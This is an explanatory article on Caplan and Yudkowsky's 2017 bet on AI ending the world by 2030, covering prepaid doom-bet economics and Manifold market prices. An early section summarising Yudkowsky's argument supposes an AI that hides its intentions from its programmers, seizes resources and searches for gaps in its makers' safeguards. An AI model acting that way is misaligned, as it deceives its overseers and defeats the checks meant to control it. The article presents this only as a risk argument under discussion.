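# The Manifold market on whether Yudkowsky wins his 2030 end-of-the-world bet with Caplan

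## What did Caplan and Yudkowsky bet, and what would settle it?

Manifold is a website where people use play money to trade on questions about the future. One of its questions is whether Eliezer Yudkowsky will win a bet he made with Bryan Caplan in January 2017. Yudkowsky wins if artificial intelligence outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030; otherwise Caplan wins.

Caplan is an economist at George Mason University who keeps a public list of his bets, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about those bets. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The two had argued publicly about those dangers the year before they bet.

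### The 2016 exchange

Caplan had challenged people who fear one particular catastrophe to explain why it should frighten them more than the ones they dismiss. Yudkowsky feared "unfriendly AI", an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals conflict with human ones. An AGI is a machine as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky answered with a chain of claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan reprinted the answer on his blog in March 2016.

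Yudkowsky's argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any goal, so a clever machine is not automatically a kind one. The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions from its programmers. His example was an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would bear people no ill will, but it could turn their atoms into paperclips. He then argued that AI might gain ability very fast, or end up far ahead of humans, or both. From these claims he concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem, and he expected it to be hard to solve. The difficulty is similar to that of building a space probe to Neptune, which engineers must get right the first time because they can't send a repair if a fault disables the antenna. An AGI with a flawed goal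 would be worse, since it might actively search for gaps in its makers' safeguards.

In *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted instrumental convergence, but he doubted rapid capability gain. He sided with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on whether AI would leap ahead suddenly, and added that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason for alarm, since humanity isn't automatically nice either. He wrote that the argument needed a premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than un-nice governments already do.

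Caplan and Yudkowsky disagree largely about which evidence counts. Caplan relies on the historical record, in which new technologies have mostly been good for people and predictions of doom have mostly been wrong. Yudkowsky replied that no trend in living standards would deflect an asteroid that astronomers could see coming, and he thought he could see the mechanism here about as clearly. Neither argument establishes when anything will happen. Caplan complained about this and wished that Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame. The bet, made ten months later, set a time frame but didn't include a probability.

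### The terms

Caplan announced the bet in January 2017 and reproduced the terms as Yudkowsky had written them. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately by PayPal. If nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 00:00 GMT on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted by the US Consumer Price Index to keep its 2017 buying power. If the index disappears or goes "totally bogus under the Trump administration", the two men will agree on another one or ask a third party to decide.

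The sum in dollars has grown a good deal since. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the index for all urban consumers at 242.8 in January 2017 and at 324.8 in September 2025, so by then the debt stood at

$200 × 324.8 ÷ 242.8 ≈ $267.50.

If prices rise by 3% a year from that point, Yudkowsky will owe about $304 in January 2030. If they rise by 2% a year, he will owe about $291. The terms don't specify a base month or a version of the index, so the two could disagree by several dollars about the amount owed. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay low.

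### Who wins in which world

Yudkowsky defines a world ended by nonaligned AI as one in which no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth and an AGI not under human control is diverting the vast bulk of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little humane value. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could one day reach and use. In 2016 he had described how he expected to lose it, with self-replicating probes spreading from the Earth at nearly the speed of light and converting every reachable galaxy into something worthless. That loss is what he cares about, but he assumed Caplan was simply predicting that people would still be around, and he wrote the rules so that living people override everything else.

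| State of the world at the deadline | Winner | How clear is the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans live on the Earth's surface | Caplan | Clear, whatever else AI has done |
| No humans remain, and an uncontrolled AGI is diverting the cosmic endowment | Yudkowsky | Clear |
| A person in control of an AGI used it to end the world on purpose | Caplan | Clear |
| Someone built an AGI and turned it loose, with the same result | Yudkowsky | Clear |
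| An asteroid, a plague or a war without AI killed everyone | Caplan | Follows from the main sentence; no separate rule |
| Life looks normal, but an AGI is hiding or the world is a simulation | Caplan | Clear |
| An uncontrolled AGI killed everyone and then broke down | Probably Yudkowsky | Unclear |
| The only survivors are underground or in space | Depends on the endowment | Unclear |
| Caplan or Yudkowsky has died | No change | Clear, but the debt may lapse |

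The rule about survivors gives Caplan a large advantage, because Yudkowsky could be right about nearly everything in his 2016 argument and still owe the money. Caplan would win if a machine takeover left a few thousand people alive, or if it was still killing people at midnight.

If everyone is dead, the winner depends on who was in control. Caplan wins if some human "specifically wanted to end it in a specific way" and had an AGI that obeyed. A builder who released an AGI merely because they thought it was a great idea was not in control, and Yudkowsky remarked that this outcome would not surprise him. The terms do not directly cover a person who wants everyone dead and releases an AGI that nobody can steer. Yudkowsky should win in that case, because the exception for Caplan requires both malice and control.

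Caplan wins the bet if humanity goes extinct from another cause, because Yudkowsky's main sentence covers only nonaligned AI. Caplan confirmed this reading in his post, writing that he would have been happy to give the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases. The outcome is less clear if a narrow military program, nothing like an AGI, starts a nuclear war that nobody survives. The short version of the bet refers to "AI", which would support Yudkowsky, but the detailed rules refer to "AGI", which would support Caplan.

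The AGI that kills everyone and then breaks down is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that it has not diverted the galaxies to anything. Yudkowsky wrote that his two-part description "shall be considered to count" as the end of the world, but he did not say that nothing else could. For doubtful cases he provided a third-party judge, who must give most weight to what becomes of the cosmic endowment. But Caplan wins without a judge if people are alive on the Earth's surface, so a judge would be needed only if nobody is. The judge would then have to be someone in a bunker, someone in space, or an upload, meaning a human mind running on a computer.

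If Caplan dies, his claim passes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his debt passes to his main heir, but only if that person inherited more than $200 of value from him. Otherwise, nobody would owe Caplan anything even if he won.

### Why Yudkowsky took the bet

A few hours after the announcement, Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in a comment under the post. In 2016 he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each and lost both. One was against AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and the other was against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Both times he had sided with the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, people with outstanding records at prediction. Caplan had again won all his bets. Caplan (2016) listed three wins from the election alone, including an even-odds bet that Trump would not concede by the Saturday after it.

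Yudkowsky proposed the bet to make use of Caplan's knack for winning bets and his own for losing them. If Caplan always wins, having him bet on the world's survival would mean that it survives. Yudkowsky required Caplan's announcement to mention this aim. He also called it "important to emphasize" that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong stance on what would happen.

This removes most of what an observer could normally learn from a bet. Someone who bets to make money shows that they think the odds are in their favour. Yudkowsky wanted to lose, had $100 in hand either way, and said he came up with the idea while joking to himself. One of Caplan's readers commented under the post that, with preferences like these, one cannot infer the belief from the bet. Another suggested that Yudkowsky was buying cheap insurance, in case Caplan's streak had some tiny influence on events. On any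 of these accounts, Yudkowsky could have accepted the terms while thinking doom by 2030 quite unlikely.

The comment contains one small piece of evidence about Yudkowsky's beliefs, though it is a gloomy intuition more than a forecast. When he asked himself what favour to request from Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask".

An older bet is more informative about Yudkowsky's views. A reader who posts as "entirelyuseless" wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Taken at face value, those stakes make sense for Yudkowsky only if he put the chance of that combination at around 1%. They are evidence of how he expected a misaligned superintelligence to turn out, but not of when he expected one.

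### Does Caplan's record still stand?

Yudkowsky's joke was based on Caplan's winning streak. Caplan later counted 20 wins in 20 settled bets, and in 2024 Metaculus put the total at more than 20 with no losses. Caplan wrote in 2020 that he would almost surely lose eventually because he was going to keep betting.

One of those wins was very narrow, and it suggests that Caplan is likely to settle this bet by its exact wording. He had bet that no major member state would withdraw from the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but was still formally a member on 1 January 2020, thirty days before its exit. Caplan claimed the win, and he reports in *Steyn on Our EU Bet* that his opponent, the commentator Mark Steyn, conceded he was "quite right". Caplan's readers have argued over whether this was a technicality.

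Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, is the one most likely to break his streak on a question about AI. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan (2023) estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and he bet $500 that AI would not do much better for years. Barnett wins if an AI of his choosing gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, in a test held by 30 January 2029.

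This bet looked bad for Caplan within three months. GPT-4 came out, and a reader ran the same midterm through it. It scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) admitted to "no small dismay". He suspected that the model had seen his earlier post during training, so he gave it a fresh exam, and it got an A on that too (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). By February 2025 traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning, a price shown beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, so a formal test should go against him. He is also likely to lose a bet that global temperature would not rise by more than 0.05°C between 2015 and 2029. Manifold's *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature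 will not rise* put his chance of winning at 5% in April 2025.

In 2016, the claim Caplan rejected most firmly was rapid capability gain. He bet against Barnett on the exam out of the same trust in base rates, which misled him about the speed of AI. He could still be right about extinction, which would take much more than fast progress, but his perfect record is weaker evidence on this subject than on others.

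### What the two men say now

Caplan has not changed his mind about extinction. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, posted in April 2026, he scoffed at the idea ("Bah!") and announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in the post), who will owe him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. He conceded that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

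If anything, Yudkowsky's position has hardened. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI. Manifold traders had bet on who would endorse the book in *Who will endorse Yudkowsky and Soares' book?* (2025). In August 2026 he debated the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky as expecting the alignment of superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions"; Irving signalled strong disagreement. Neither the book's title nor that remark gives a date, but Yudkowsky wins the bet only if the world ends before 2030.

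## Does paying the pessimist first make such a bet work?

An ordinary bet on extinction can never pay someone who correctly predicts it. *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a forum post, gives the example of Alice, who thinks the world will end in a year, and Bob, who doesn't. If they agree to settle afterwards, either Alice pays Bob or they both die, so she has no reason to bet, however certain she is. Instead, Bob can pay Alice today, so that she has a year to enjoy the money. If the world survives, she returns it with interest, plus a penalty for being wrong.

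People had proposed prepaid bets like Caplan and Yudkowsky's before. Yudkowsky himself suggested one in 2007, in which someone who expected the end in 2030 would pay an ounce of gold a year to someone who expected it in 2020. After 2020, the second person would pay the first two ounces a year. The economist Garett Jones, writing on Econlib (2012), called his own version an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. He guessed that a pessimist who takes $1 today should offer $2 in twelve years if they can put up collateral, and maybe $4 if they can't. Those amounts imply annual interest rates of about 5.9% and 12.2%. Caplan got roughly the lower rate, with protection against inflation but no collateral.

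### The odds from each side

If Caplan wins, he doubles his money after inflation in thirteen years, a return of about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) − 1). If safe investments had paid that much after inflation, he could have doubled his $100 without the bet. Caplan therefore called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below that level. He thought such high rates very unlikely, though still far more likely than doomsday.

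For Yudkowsky, the useful figure is the break-even probability, the chance of doom at which he neither gains nor loses on average. The $200 he would repay after thirteen years costs him less than $200 today, because he can earn interest in the meantime. Write p for the chance of doom and r for the real interest rate. He breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³,

which rearranges to

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

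At a real return of 0%, the break-even probability of the world ending is 50%. It falls to about 35% at a return of 2%, 17% at 4%, and roughly zero at 5.5%. So a person who could earn a real 5.5% elsewhere should take Yudkowsky's side even if they expect the world to be fine.

By the same equation, Caplan gains on average at a real rate of 2% as long as the chance that he never gets paid is below 35%. Both men can therefore expect a profit if Yudkowsky puts p above 35% and Caplan puts it below. Strictly, p has to include extinction from any cause, since Caplan can't collect then.

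The calculation assumes that money will be as useful to Yudkowsky in 2030 as it was in 2017, apart from interest, and that he will repay if he is alive.

### Is it only a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The cash flows are the same. *Loans are bets on doom* shows that a ten-year version, with $100 paid now and $200 paid back later, is equivalent to a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest deferred to the end. Some lenders offer nearly the same thing as a balloon loan, usually secured by land, in which the borrower repays the principal in one lump at the end.

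Robin Hanson had raised a similar problem with the 2007 proposal. He argued that the price of such bets would just reproduce interest rates. Those rates reflect both how much people prefer money now to money later and whether they expect anyone to be around to repay, and the two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky came to agree, describing Hanson's objection as "a bit knockdown" in the discussion under *[link] Betting on bad futures*.

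A prepaid bet is therefore evidence of a belief only to the extent that it costs more than an ordinary loan. Yudkowsky's may have cost more. A bank loan of $100 at 6% would grow to about $213 by 2030, whereas he will owe Caplan something like $300, because his debt also rises with prices. If he could have got the bank loan, he paid a premium for Caplan's money. That would normally be a sign of pessimism, but it is weaker evidence here because Yudkowsky wanted to lose. When a reader emailed Caplan about the comparison with loans, he replied that these were the best odds he could get.

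The interest rate also depends partly on what everyone else believes about doom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that existential risk from unaligned AI would cause high real interest rates under every mainstream economic model. The intuition is that people save less for a future they doubt they will see. If most savers shared Yudkowsky's fears, Caplan might have found 5.5% a poor return.

In the end, Sumner thought the bet was fine if its purpose was for two prominent intellectuals to go on record in a way that people would notice.

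### Will the pessimist repay, and from what?

Jones thought the real obstacle to these deals was whether the pessimist could be trusted. Ted Sanders, another commenter on Caplan's post, thought the value of this bet depended mostly on whether both men, or their estates, would remember it and bother to settle. A reader called Sam argued that Yudkowsky's credit risk rises with his belief that the world will end, because a person who truly expects the end has every reason to spend all they have before it comes.

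If Caplan rules out doom entirely and can earn a 2% real return elsewhere, he still breaks even with a 35% chance that Yudkowsky fails to pay. The actual chance seems much lower, since Yudkowsky's reputation is presumably worth more to him than $300. Default becomes a serious risk when the stakes are large or the two sides are strangers.

Suppose instead that Yudkowsky sets the repayment aside on the first day. At a real rate of 2%, he needs about $155 to have $200 in 2030. Caplan has given him $100, so he is $55 poorer than if he had never bet. A pessimist who keeps a full reserve therefore loses money whether or not the world ends. Users of LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about these bets for years, regard this as the basic flaw in the design. Collateral doesn't obviously help, because the pessimist would be just as happy to sell it and skip the bet, as one user replied under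 *[link] Betting on bad futures*.

But few people need a separate reserve for a debt this small. Someone with a job and a pension fund keeps most of their savings anyway, in case the world survives. They can spend the extra $100 now and repay $200 later from savings or wages. If the world ends, they will have had an extra $100 to enjoy. They can also use a house as collateral while living in it. This works less well as the debt grows. Once the debt approaches everything the pessimist owns and can expect to earn, they can't spend the money and still repay the debt.

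The other assumption, that money keeps its value to the bettor, also fails, though less obviously. If Yudkowsky expected to be so much richer by 2030 that a dollar would matter half as much to him, his break-even probability would fall to zero even with no interest. If he expected to be poor, it would rise above 50%. *Loans are bets on doom* groups a utopia of abundance with extinction because money stops mattering in both. So a person who thinks AI will make everyone extremely rich by 2030 should also want Yudkowsky's side of the bet.

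These practical objections matter little when the stake is $100, because neither man will notice the money. But for the same reason, the bet provides little evidence of either man's sincerity. Silas Barta, commenting on Caplan's post, mocked the idea of signalling sincerity about "the most weighty matters of the day" with trivial sums.

### Would a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

If a prepaid bet is a loan, people who expect doom can borrow from a bank instead of betting with Caplan. Caplan argued in 2026 that an "AI doomer" who took their own view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and said he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. Chow and colleagues make the milder point that anyone who thinks financial markets are wrong about AI can borrow cheaply today.

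How much borrowing would be rational? A toy model gives some idea. Give a person the same income before and after the deadline, and let them borrow on Caplan's terms, repaying double if the world survives. Assume that each extra dollar matters less the more they already have (logarithmic utility, in the jargon). The share of one period's income they should borrow is then

(2p − 1) ÷ (4 − 2p).

People who put the risk of doom at 50% or below should borrow nothing. At 70% they should borrow about 15% of their income, and at 90% about 36%. They can never borrow more than half, because repaying it would leave them nothing to live on if they survived. Cheaper loans would raise all these figures but not change the pattern. Heavy borrowing makes sense for people who are nearly certain of doom. It is a poor strategy for someone who puts the risk at 30%, which is still very high, because the debt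 could ruin their life if they survived.

*You can't really bet on doom*, a reply to Caplan and the economist Tyler Cowen, adds that a pessimist can be right about doom but wrong about the date. If the debt is due in 2030 and the world ends in 2032, the pessimist goes bankrupt first. The reply also cites research showing that people who learn they are dying change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical bills. If that is right, an ordinary-looking pension is weak evidence that somebody doesn't believe in AI doom.

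Caplan's argument has some force against the extreme cases. The same essay quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement, and the professor avoided the question, though someone that certain should have had an answer. Other pessimists have acted on their beliefs in a small way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has said that his short AI timelines are why his family hasn't paid off its student loans and why he bought a car on the longest credit he could get. We should expect someone who is worried but prudent to borrow on roughly that scale.

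### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has gone further than anyone else in taking such bets publicly. His first was with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had given mostly to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

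Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, so he worried about default instead. Global shares had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum on average, and he expected to receive 90%.

Caplan made his bet with Colbourn in April 2026, about 3.7 years before the deadline. The real return is between 20% and 21% a year, whichever day in April he paid.

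| Bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives (before inflation) | Yearly real return | Break-even at r = 0 | At r = 2% | At r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 20–21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |

For Colbourn's terms to be fair, extinction must be much more likely, and likely sooner, than Yudkowsky's terms required. At a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky's terms are fair if the chance of extinction is a steady 3% or so a year, and Colbourn's are fair if it is about 15%.

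His stated beliefs were close to that. In the comments under Grilo's post he gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which made the first bet roughly fair by his own estimate. He also expected his investments, mostly in start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if the world survived. On that assumption he would come out ahead even if there were no chance of doom, so his willingness to bet reflects his confidence in his investments as much as his beliefs about AI.

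Other commenters told Colbourn he had a bad deal. One calculated that he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 four years later, even at high interest. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, but at around 10% and with no guarantee the rate would stay there. But his main motive was to show he was serious, and he thought PauseAI could do more with the money in 2024 than in 2028. He had offered to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to guarantee payment in a way that would satisfy strangers. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't hold up in court, and an automated contract would have required him to lock up much more than he owed.

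### Betting on something survivors can collect

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different design in 2026. He accepted the reserve and default objections and concluded that pessimists should stop betting on extinction and instead bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. A pessimist who bets that a moratorium will pass loses money if it fails, but they then expect to die sooner and have less use for money. If it passes, they collect in a world where they expect to live. Nobody has to pay in advance, and anyone with a view on the politics can take the other side.

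Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that a dollar is worth half as much to them if it fails. They should be willing to pay up to 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, while someone with the same forecast who values a dollar equally either way would pay at most 10 cents. This gives the pessimist a reason to trade that an ordinary bet on extinction doesn't. But if many pessimists paid this premium, the market would overstate the chance of a moratorium, and an outsider couldn't tell how much of the price came from fear of AI and how much from political judgement.

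One critic doubted that pessimists could tell which side to take, because someone who wants money to reduce the risk has little use for it if excellent policies pass or if nothing comes close to passing. They would want it most when the outcome is close. Another pointed out that a $100 bet on a moratorium offers $100 to anyone who can block it, and ties up money the pessimist could have spent campaigning for the moratorium.

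## How does the Manifold question work, and how has it been priced?

On Manifold, anyone can take either side of the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet without paying anybody in advance. Traders bet with mana, the site's play currency, which they can't convert to cash. New users get Ṁ1,000. Manifold also ran separate sweepstakes markets with cash prizes for a while, and was still advertising them in March 2025.

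### How trades become a percentage

Traders buy YES or NO shares. Each share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves that way and nothing otherwise. At a price of 5%, a YES share costs Ṁ0.05 and a NO share Ṁ0.95, so someone who buys NO and is right gains about 5% on their stake.

The percentage on the page is the price set by an automated market maker, a program that will always sell YES or NO shares. Polymarket, a real-money rival, has no such program, and its price is usually the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. A Manifold user measured prices in these two ways when comparing the sites for an undergraduate thesis.

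The market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares. In the simplest version (Manifold's adds a weighting), every trade must leave the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares unchanged, and the price is

NO shares ÷ (YES shares + NO shares).

Suppose the pool holds 1,900 YES shares and 100 NO shares, which makes the price 5%. Someone spends Ṁ50 on YES. A YES share and a NO share together are always worth Ṁ1, so the program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool. It then gives the buyer YES shares until the number of YES shares in the pool multiplied by the number of NO shares is back at 190,000. The buyer gets about 683 shares, the pool keeps about 1,267 YES and 150 NO, and the price rises to 10.6%.

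Returning the price to 5% requires spending about Ṁ633 on NO shares, for a profit of only Ṁ50 if the world survives. So at low prices, a small bet on doom raises the percentage a lot, and undoing it takes a much bigger bet. With a larger pool, both bets have to be bigger, but the ratio between them stays the same. Traders can also leave standing offers at a price they choose, which absorb some of the swings.

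Early prices mean very little. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a 2023 market on whether a major statement about AI would come out by the end of May. It reports that every Manifold market opens at 50%, and that traders with no evidence about the statement quickly pushed this one down to 10%. Only one person bet YES on the first day.

### Resolution, N/A and loans

The person who creates a Manifold question normally decides how it resolves, but Manifold itself manages some questions, including one on whether Matthew Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu will win a bet about AI milestones.

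A creator can also resolve a question N/A, which cancels the trades and returns everyone's mana. Yudkowsky has promised to do this in 2027 for his own question, "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2030?", so that traders can act on their fears without waiting for the end. Until then, any profit or loss shows up in a trader's current wealth. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a survey of forecasts on LessWrong, describes this as a bet on how the price will move, since a trader can buy YES, wait for the price to rise and sell. The profit may not last, though, because if N/A returns everyone's mana, it should also take back the gains of people who sold early.

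Loans matter for questions that take years to resolve. In the past, Manifold has automatically lent traders interest-free mana against their bets, so a bet resolving in 2030 didn't tie up their whole stake. But the site can change its loan terms, so traders can't count on them lasting until 2030.

### The question about the bet

Dated copies of Manifold pages show prices for several related questions but not for the one on Yudkowsky and Caplan. They also don't show its exact title, rules, creator, opening and closing dates, or trading volume. The related questions are the nearest substitute for its price history.

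Other questions about bets suggest what its rules might be. The one on Barnett and Besiroglu resolves YES if they win under the terms of their own offer, which the page reproduces. The one on Caplan's climate bet follows a matching Metaculus question, which uses Caplan's public statements, or official temperature data if he makes none. For the bet with Yudkowsky, both methods should give NO if people are walking around in January 2030. The methods could give different answers if the two men disagreed about an unusual case or settled early.

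These questions tend to be small. In September 2024 the question on Barnett and Besiroglu had 24 traders, and in April 2025 the one on the climate bet had six. With six traders, one mistaken bet could have set the price. A Manifold user reported under the climate question that they had almost bet the wrong way because the site had cut off the title and the threshold looked like 5°C instead of 0.05°C.

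### Prices of the related questions

The most similar market with a dated price is "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?", by the user Martin Randall. A copy of a Manifold page from September 2024 lists it at 7% and Yudkowsky's N/A version at 12%. By early 2025, when *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compared them, Randall's had fallen to 5% and Yudkowsky's had risen to 13%.

More recent prices are available for questions with later deadlines. In June 2026, Manifold's *Markets by James Bills* listed AI extinction before 2060 at 12%, with 209 traders. Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard* listed extinction before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million, presumably in mana.

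| Will this happen? | September 2024 | Early 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Randall) | 7% | 5% | no reading |
| AI wipes out humanity by 2030, N/A in 2027 (Yudkowsky) | 12% | 13% | no reading |
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | no reading | 5% | no reading |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2060 | no reading | 12–13% | 12% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | no reading | 12–13% | 14% |

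A separate question covers human extinction from any cause before 2030. It resolves NO if at least one biological human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030, but the rules give no condition for YES. When Randall objected, another user, apparently the creator, replied that YES was certainly the intent if everyone was dead, but that they couldn't promise to be able to implement it. They added that if every human had been uploaded, no biological humans would remain, but the uploads with winning bets could still collect their mana.

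That question has no dated price. One comment, probably from 2023 because the thread refers to "the next seven years", defends a figure of 14% as not absurd. The writer multiplied five forecasts from Metaculus:

- a 50% chance of weak AGI by the beginning of 2027;
- a 48% chance that a superintelligent one follows within three years;
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly;
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe which kills a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%;
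- a 40% chance that a fall of 95% ends in extinction.

The product is 3.6%. The commenter considered this too low because the steps are correlated. If weak AGI comes early, superintelligence probably follows fast. That is reasonable, but the correlation would have to be strong to raise 3.6% to 14%. The commenter also acknowledged that Metaculus' direct forecast was far lower, at 1.4% for extinction by 2100.

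The Manifold thread also cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and subject experts about such risks in 2022. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 ranged from 1% to 6%, with the superforecasters at 1%. Because that figure includes extinction by 2030, the superforecasters could not consistently have put the chance for 2030 above 1%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and most of the AI progress that worries people today.

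### Do the prices fit together?

Logic limits how these prices can relate to each other, whatever the true risk is:

P(Yudkowsky wins) ≤ P(AI extinction by 2030) ≤ P(extinction from any cause by 2030).

The first inequality has a minor exception, because Yudkowsky might win even if a few people survived in orbit. But the bet's other conditions favour Caplan much more, since he also wins if someone deliberately uses an obedient AGI to kill everyone, which should count as YES on Randall's question. A trader who accepted Randall's 5% in early 2025 should therefore have paid less than Ṁ0.05 for a share in Yudkowsky winning. Traders may not have priced it that way, though, since they have violated the second inequality.

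The apparent creator of the any-cause question pointed out in the comments on Manifold that it had at one point traded below Randall's. Together, the two prices implied that humanity was more likely to die out from AI than to die out at all. The commenter was "not at all surprised" and gave two reasons. The first was the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it. "AI kills everyone" is easier to imagine than "everyone is dead by 2030 for some reason". The second was that traders have little incentive to correct a price when the winners can't collect.

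Randall's and Yudkowsky's questions cover practically the same event, yet their prices were five points apart in September 2024 and eight points apart a few months later. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that part of the gap comes from the incentive to bet NO on Randall's version, and that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his question. Those people might know more about AI than other traders or just be more pessimistic, and the prices don't show which.

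The 13% on Yudkowsky's question looks odd beside a Manifold question about a smaller disaster. In March 2025, seven traders put a 5% chance on AI killing more than 5% of humans within three months at some point before 2030. That should be at least as likely as extinction, because extinction would almost have to include it. Even a slow extinction would cross the threshold at some stage, since killing everyone between March 2025 and the end of 2029 means killing an average of about 5.2% of the starting population every three months. The 5% matched the probability on Randall's question, which is coherent if nearly every disaster on that scale kills everyone. A comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's takes roughly this view, calling it a narrow case for AI to kill half a billion people and leave Manifold able to pay out. The commenter thought the most likely route was a pandemic that somebody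 built with an AI well short of superintelligence.

Prices on the long-dated questions imply a 12–13% chance that AI kills everyone by 2060. If the chance by 2030 is already 13%, there must be almost no risk in the thirty years between. Randall's 5% for 2030 would leave seven or eight points for those decades, which is at least possible. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reads the flat prices from 2060 to 2150 as a sign that forecasters don't expect an AI catastrophe in that period. It also notes that traders have little reason to bet on questions that won't resolve for decades. This seems the better explanation for why prices barely change when the deadline moves by ninety years.

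Forecasts on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of trading, were much lower again. In early 2025 its users gave a 33% chance that some disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one did. They also gave a 50% chance that an AI disaster of that size would wipe out most of humanity. Multiplying the three gives 6.6% for the whole century, half of what traders on Yudkowsky's question gave for total extinction within five years. But the forecasters disagreed widely. On the last question, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 15% to 87.5%.

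Either figure for 2030 is compatible with another Manifold price, which implies a 32% chance of human extinction if someone develops superintelligence by that year. If only a superintelligence could kill everyone by then, Randall's 5% requires at least a 16% chance that one arrives in time (5 ÷ 32), and Yudkowsky's 13% requires at least a 41% chance. Forecasters on both sites gave roughly even odds or better of AGI before 2030, so neither requirement is absurd.

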